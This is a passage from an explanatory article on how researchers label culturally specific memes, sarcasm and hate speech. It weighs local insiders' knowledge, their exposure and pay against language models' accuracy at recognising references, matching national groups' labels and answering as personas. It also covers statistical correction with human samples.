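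Loakman and colleagues warn against automatically treating native speakers as a gold standard. A project can recruit insiders of different ages, regions and political views, and check a sample of their labels against those of the people who wrote the material. It can also separate the question of what a meme refers to from whether it is offensive. Insiders are better placed to explain the reference, but they have no special authority over whether an Indian reader should find the meme offensive.

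The most serious objection to careful labelling by a few people is that each of them sees a great deal of harmful material. Each of the seven volunteers who worked for Sharshar and colleagues labelled all 10,207 jokes, memes and videos in the dataset, 5,522 of which were labelled harmful in the final version. If a project sends hateful local memes to insiders, some of those insiders will belong to the group under attack.

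To address this problem, Sakib and colleagues had their annotators work in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with compulsory breaks, let them skip any meme or pass it to someone else, and talked with them every week about how they were coping. The pay was low, at 5 taka per meme. At ten minutes per meme, that comes to 30 taka an hour, or about 25 US cents. The researchers say that they consulted the annotators and considered the rate reasonable for student assistants. In the review by Loakman and colleagues, the five papers that reported pay gave rates from about $9 to $20 an hour.

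A project can reduce how much upsetting material insiders see, since higher pay doesn't make it less upsetting. Outsiders can label open calls for violence and ordinary slurs in the first stage, because recognising these takes no local knowledge. Insiders would then see only the memes that outsiders couldn't judge, and they should be able to decline those too.

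## Can language models replace missing local annotators?

The training data of language models contains more text about Accrington, Terri Schiavo and West Ham than most annotators will ever read. A model can also sort thousands of hateful memes without anyone having to look at them. A project that can't find enough insiders could therefore have a model label the items, use it to help human annotators understand references, or prompt it to answer as a member of the missing group.

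Labelling and explaining both depend on whether the model recognises the reference. To imitate a group, the model also has to predict what its members would miss or find offensive.

American evaluators in the study by Niu and colleagues mostly preferred GPT-4's labels for GoEmotions comments to the original ones, which gives some reason for optimism about labelling.

### Do models recognise the joke?

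Zhu and colleagues gave four models the same test on American memes that their Chinese participants had taken. The last row of the table shows the score for answering "neutral" or "humorous" every time.

| | Choosing the explanation | Sentiment | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 54.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 68.8% | 40.4% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 55.2% | 35.3% | 32.4% |
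| GLM-4V | 52.8% | 37.7% | 64.2% |
| Chinese participants | 58.8% | 45.0% | 48.9% |
| Same answer every time | – | at least 46% | at least 57% |

GPT-4o beat the participants on all three tasks, but the three smaller models did worse than them on sentiment. Qwen and GLM did much better than the participants on emotion, though always ticking "humorous" would have scored at most about eight points lower than either model.

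The explanation test may overstate the models' ability, because many correct answers had a standard opening that a model could have used to identify them as easily as a participant could.

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for 26 models, many of them much newer than these, on the Chinese and English memes in MemeBench. The models explained each meme in their own words, without multiple-choice options or web access. Gemini 3.1 Pro met every requirement on the checklist for 60.3% of the memes, GPT-5.6 Sol for 40.9% and Claude Opus 5 for 38.3%, compared with 83% for the two insiders on their smaller sample.

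Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because it turned the human explanations into checklists and was one of the two models that marked the answers. The ranking hardly changed when either model marked alone, but the checklists' wording could still favour Gemini.

Gemini scored 76.7% on the English memes and 49.9% on the Chinese ones. The two sets came from different websites and covered different topics, so language may not explain the whole gap. All 26 models were more reliable at describing what was visible than at supplying the background knowledge.

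Some of the cheaper models that will appeal to teams with a lot to label are much weaker in particular languages. Dipto and colleagues had models explain the South Asian memes in MemeCULT-1K. The table gives average ratings out of 5 for explanations based on the meme alone.

| Model | English memes | Bengali memes | Hindi memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.70 | 3.84 | 4.03 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.82 | 3.54 | 3.99 |
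| GPT-5 Nano | 3.04 | 1.98 | 3.37 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 2.19 | 1.32 | 2.16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these ratings, and human raters broadly agreed with them on a sample. The Bengali memes needed cultural knowledge less often than the English ones (31% compared with 41%), so the weaker models may have had trouble with the language rather than the cultural references.

For sarcasm in plain text, the best comparison of national varieties of English is BESSTIE. *‘Are you joking, mate?’* (Pearls and Irritations, 2025), by BESSTIE co-author Aditya Joshi, reports that nine models, including versions of Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, detected sarcasm 62% of the time in Australian English and about 57% of the time in both Indian and British English. If the models mainly lacked knowledge of non-Western countries, we would expect them to do better on British sarcasm than on Indian. Native speakers agreed only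 moderately on the labels, which limits what the scores can show.

### Explaining a reference to a person

A project that doesn't trust a model's labels could still use the model to supply facts its annotators don't know. An annotator would see a note such as "Accrington gets a lot of rain" next to the tweet before labelling it. None of the studies in this section tested whether seeing a model's notes improved annotators' labels, but some tested how accurate such notes would be.

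In *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,458 phrases popular on the Chinese internet. One is "treetree", which means "crunchy" and imitates a livestreamer's pronunciation of the Chinese word. Human raters judged whether models gave the right meaning and origin for 240 of the phrases. In a separate test, models chose which of five phrases belonged in a sentence, first without help and then with each phrase's meaning provided.

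| | Meaning fully accurate | Origin fully accurate | Right phrase, unaided | Right phrase, meanings supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.6% | 35.4% | 80.9% | 89.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 68.5% | 35.9% | 76.4% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 18.5% | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.0% | 14.4% | 71.8% | 88.1% |
| Three people | – | – | 88.6% | – |

When given the meanings, all four models did about as well as people who weren't given them. A short, correct note can therefore make up for a lot of missing knowledge, at least for a model.

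But the models were unreliable sources of such notes. Raters rejected 37% of the meanings that GPT-4o gave, though the 240 phrases included equal numbers of six kinds, so difficult ones such as puns on sound were over-represented. When models got these puns wrong, they often explained something else that sounded similar, and an annotator who didn't know the slang would have no way of noticing.

Giving annotators a wrong name can do more harm than giving them none. In MemeCULT-1K, 41% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on English memes and 39% of its errors on Hindi memes involved misidentifying a person or reference. Annotators who don't recognise a face may look it up, but they have less reason to do so if they already have a note that confidently identifies the person.

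Web searches help models explain memes slightly better. Wang and colleagues built a system that matches a meme to a list of characters and works, then searches for those names. In four models, this raised the share of complete explanations by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Searching also made the models' descriptions of the images less complete, but that matters less if the model only writes notes for an annotator who can see the image.

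### Whose labels do models match?

Recognising a reference isn't enough to judge whether a meme is hateful. Bui and colleagues compared five large models' labels with those from each country in Multi3Hate. They varied the language of the memes and whether the prompt repeated the caption, which gave 50 combinations of model, language and prompt. The models matched American labels best in 42 of these, and Indian labels worst in 30.

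The table shows GPT-4o's results on the English memes, next to the score for calling every meme hate speech.

| Labels from | GPT-4o | Always "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75.8% | 51% |
| Germany | 72.2% | 59% |
| Mexico | 69.2% | 55% |
| China | 68.7% | 63% |
| India | 63.1% | 60% |

GPT-4o matched American labels 25 points better than giving the same answer every time would have, but Indian labels only three points better. The gap could exist even if GPT-4o understood what Indians would object to. Americans labelled the fewest memes as hate speech, so a model that used the label equally rarely would match theirs best for that reason alone.

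Lee and colleagues found a smaller gap for the English posts in CREHate, where GPT-4 matched 80.6% of American labels and 74.7% of Singaporean ones. GPT-4 still did better on American labels when all of a country's annotators agreed (95.3% against 87.1%), so lower agreement among Singaporeans doesn't explain the whole gap. The older GPT-3.5, however, matched Singaporean labels slightly better than American ones.

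GPT-4 may have learned some of this from earlier annotators. Workers in the United States and Canada had already labelled the mainly American posts in CREHate for a public dataset, and GPT-4 might have seen those labels in training. The people who rate a chatbot's answers could also influence it. Casola and colleagues found that ChatGPT's irony labels were closer to those of younger annotators than to those of older ones in seven of eight languages. They point out that most of the people who had rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model were under 35. But young people also write a lot of the text on the internet, so the raters may not be the cause.

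Newer models may not represent every group equally well either. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested three models and found that they consistently performed better for some demographic groups than for others and labelled too much content as harmful. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) warns that a model can match the overall average without matching any group. If half the annotators rate a joke 1 for offensiveness and the other half rate it 5, a model that answers 3 matches the average but is two points away from every annotator's rating.

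### Answering as someone else

One possible remedy is to tell the model whose view to take. Zhu and colleagues asked their four models to answer first as a native of America and then as a native of China. Answering as an American raised the emotion scores of all four models and the sentiment scores of three, but made all four worse at choosing the explanation.

GLM's results make it doubtful that the models were drawing on American knowledge. Its emotion score rose from 64.2% to 67.5% when it answered as an American, but to 77.2% when it answered as a Chinese person. The scoring didn't penalise extra emotions, so any prompt that led a model to select more of them could have raised its score.

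GPT-4o also imitated the Chinese participants poorly. When it answered as a Chinese person, it chose the right explanation 72.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the participants. A project that used it to predict what Chinese annotators would misunderstand would expect too few mistakes.

Naming a country didn't help with hate speech. When Bui and colleagues mentioned India in the prompt for Hindi memes, GPT-4o's agreement with Indian labels fell from 63.9% to 61.2%. Writing the prompt in the local language made no reliable difference for GPT-4o. In CREHate, asking whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" lowered GPT-4's agreement with Singaporean labels from 74.7% to 73.3%.

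Results for irony are mixed. When Casola and colleagues told PolyLM, a fairly weak multilingual model, that it was Indian, its F1 score against Indian annotators' labels rose from 0.435 to 0.452. Showing it six replies that Indian annotators had labelled differently from others lowered the score to 0.405. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) describes an Italian irony test in which only one of four models improved when given the annotators' personal details.

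*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested personas on eight models, including several from 2026. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the model's. These are the average errors for four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain prompt | Persona | Ten examples with human ratings |
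|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 6.0 |

The personas, which gave an annotator's gender, age and education, made two of these four models clearly worse and helped the other two little, if at all. Ten rated examples helped three of the four, and the improvement in one was very large. On politeness, however, a persona reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's error from 12.0 to 6.6 points, so a project can't know in advance whether a persona will help.

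*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) suggests that personas often disappoint because researchers use them to simulate individuals, whose answers vary widely within any group. A group's average is easier to estimate. A simpler problem with jokes is that a persona adds no facts. Telling a model that it comes from Accrington doesn't help if it has never learned that the town is rainy.

### Correcting a model with a human sample

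A project that wants to know how common sarcasm is, rather than which texts are sarcastic, can correct a model's answer with a fairly small number of human labels. The model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the difference between them in the sample gives the correction:

corrected share = model's share in all texts + (people's share − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model labels 20% of 10,000 texts as sarcastic. Insiders check 500 of them and find that it missed 60 sarcastic texts and wrongly labelled 15 sincere ones. The model therefore undercounted sarcastic texts in the sample by 45, or 9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 29%, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. Using only the insiders' 500 labels would give a margin of about 4.0 points, and insiders would have to label about 725 texts to reach 3.3 points without the model.

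Mehrotra and colleagues extend this method to estimate a separate average for each group of annotators. They start with a random sample, use it to predict which groups the model represents worst, and collect more labels from those groups. They then give texts from those groups less weight, so the extra labels don't distort the result.

GPT-5.2 alone misjudged the average offensiveness rating of people over 50 by at least 24 percentage points. With 200 human ratings spread across all ages, the error fell to 5.6 points when the researchers chose the ratings at random and to 5.2 when they targeted the groups with the weakest estimates. Averaged over all three age groups, random selection had the smaller error (3.9 points, against 6.0 for targeting), so it is often good enough.

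They also studied irony, using the English part of MultiPICo and an open model, gpt-oss-120b. With a plain prompt, the model's answers differed from 27% to 36% of individual labels, depending on the annotator's nationality, and the differences between nationalities weren't statistically significant. But annotators of each nationality had called only 28% to 37% of the replies ironic, so always answering "not ironic" would have been wrong about as often. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether the model understands Indian irony as well as British irony.

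Correction adjusts the estimated total but leaves the individual labels unchanged. In the example above, the model has probably missed about 1,200 sarcastic texts, and the method doesn't show which ones, so a training set would still contain the errors. The corrected estimate also depends on the accuracy of the human labels in the sample. If outsiders label the sample and miss the same jokes as the model, the corrected figure will be wrong too, and its narrow margin of error will make it look more reliable than it is.

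### A second opinion

A language model may be more useful for checking outside annotators' labels than for replacing local annotators. It recognises many references that a given outside annotator misses, so when their labels differ, it is a sign that the text may depend on local knowledge.

In the earlier budget for 10,000 texts, a majority of five outsiders gets 32% of the 1,000 local texts right. Suppose a model is right on 90% of ordinary texts and 75% of local ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the outsiders'. If five insiders label every text on which the model and the outsiders' majority disagree, they will label about 590 local texts and 1,320 ordinary ones. Accuracy on local texts rises to about 80%, for around $8,800 plus the cost of running the model. The earlier two-stage design reached 75% for $8,000.

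The gain is smaller if the model learned its mistakes from people like the outsiders. If the model misses only jokes that the outsiders also miss, accuracy on local texts is about 72%.

A model could also request context instead of guessing. *Nek Minit* (2025), which extends BESSTIE, lets models answer "needs context". An Australian and an Indian each explained 150 sarcastic texts from their own country, and the researchers compared the models' explanations with theirs. All the test texts were sarcastic, so the results can't show how often a model would request context it didn't need.

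Insiders also have to check some of the texts on which the model and the outsiders agree. In the example with unrelated mistakes, both would give the same wrong label to about 170 local texts. A random check of 500 of the texts they agree on would find only about 11 of these, which would reveal the problem but leave most of the wrong labels in place.
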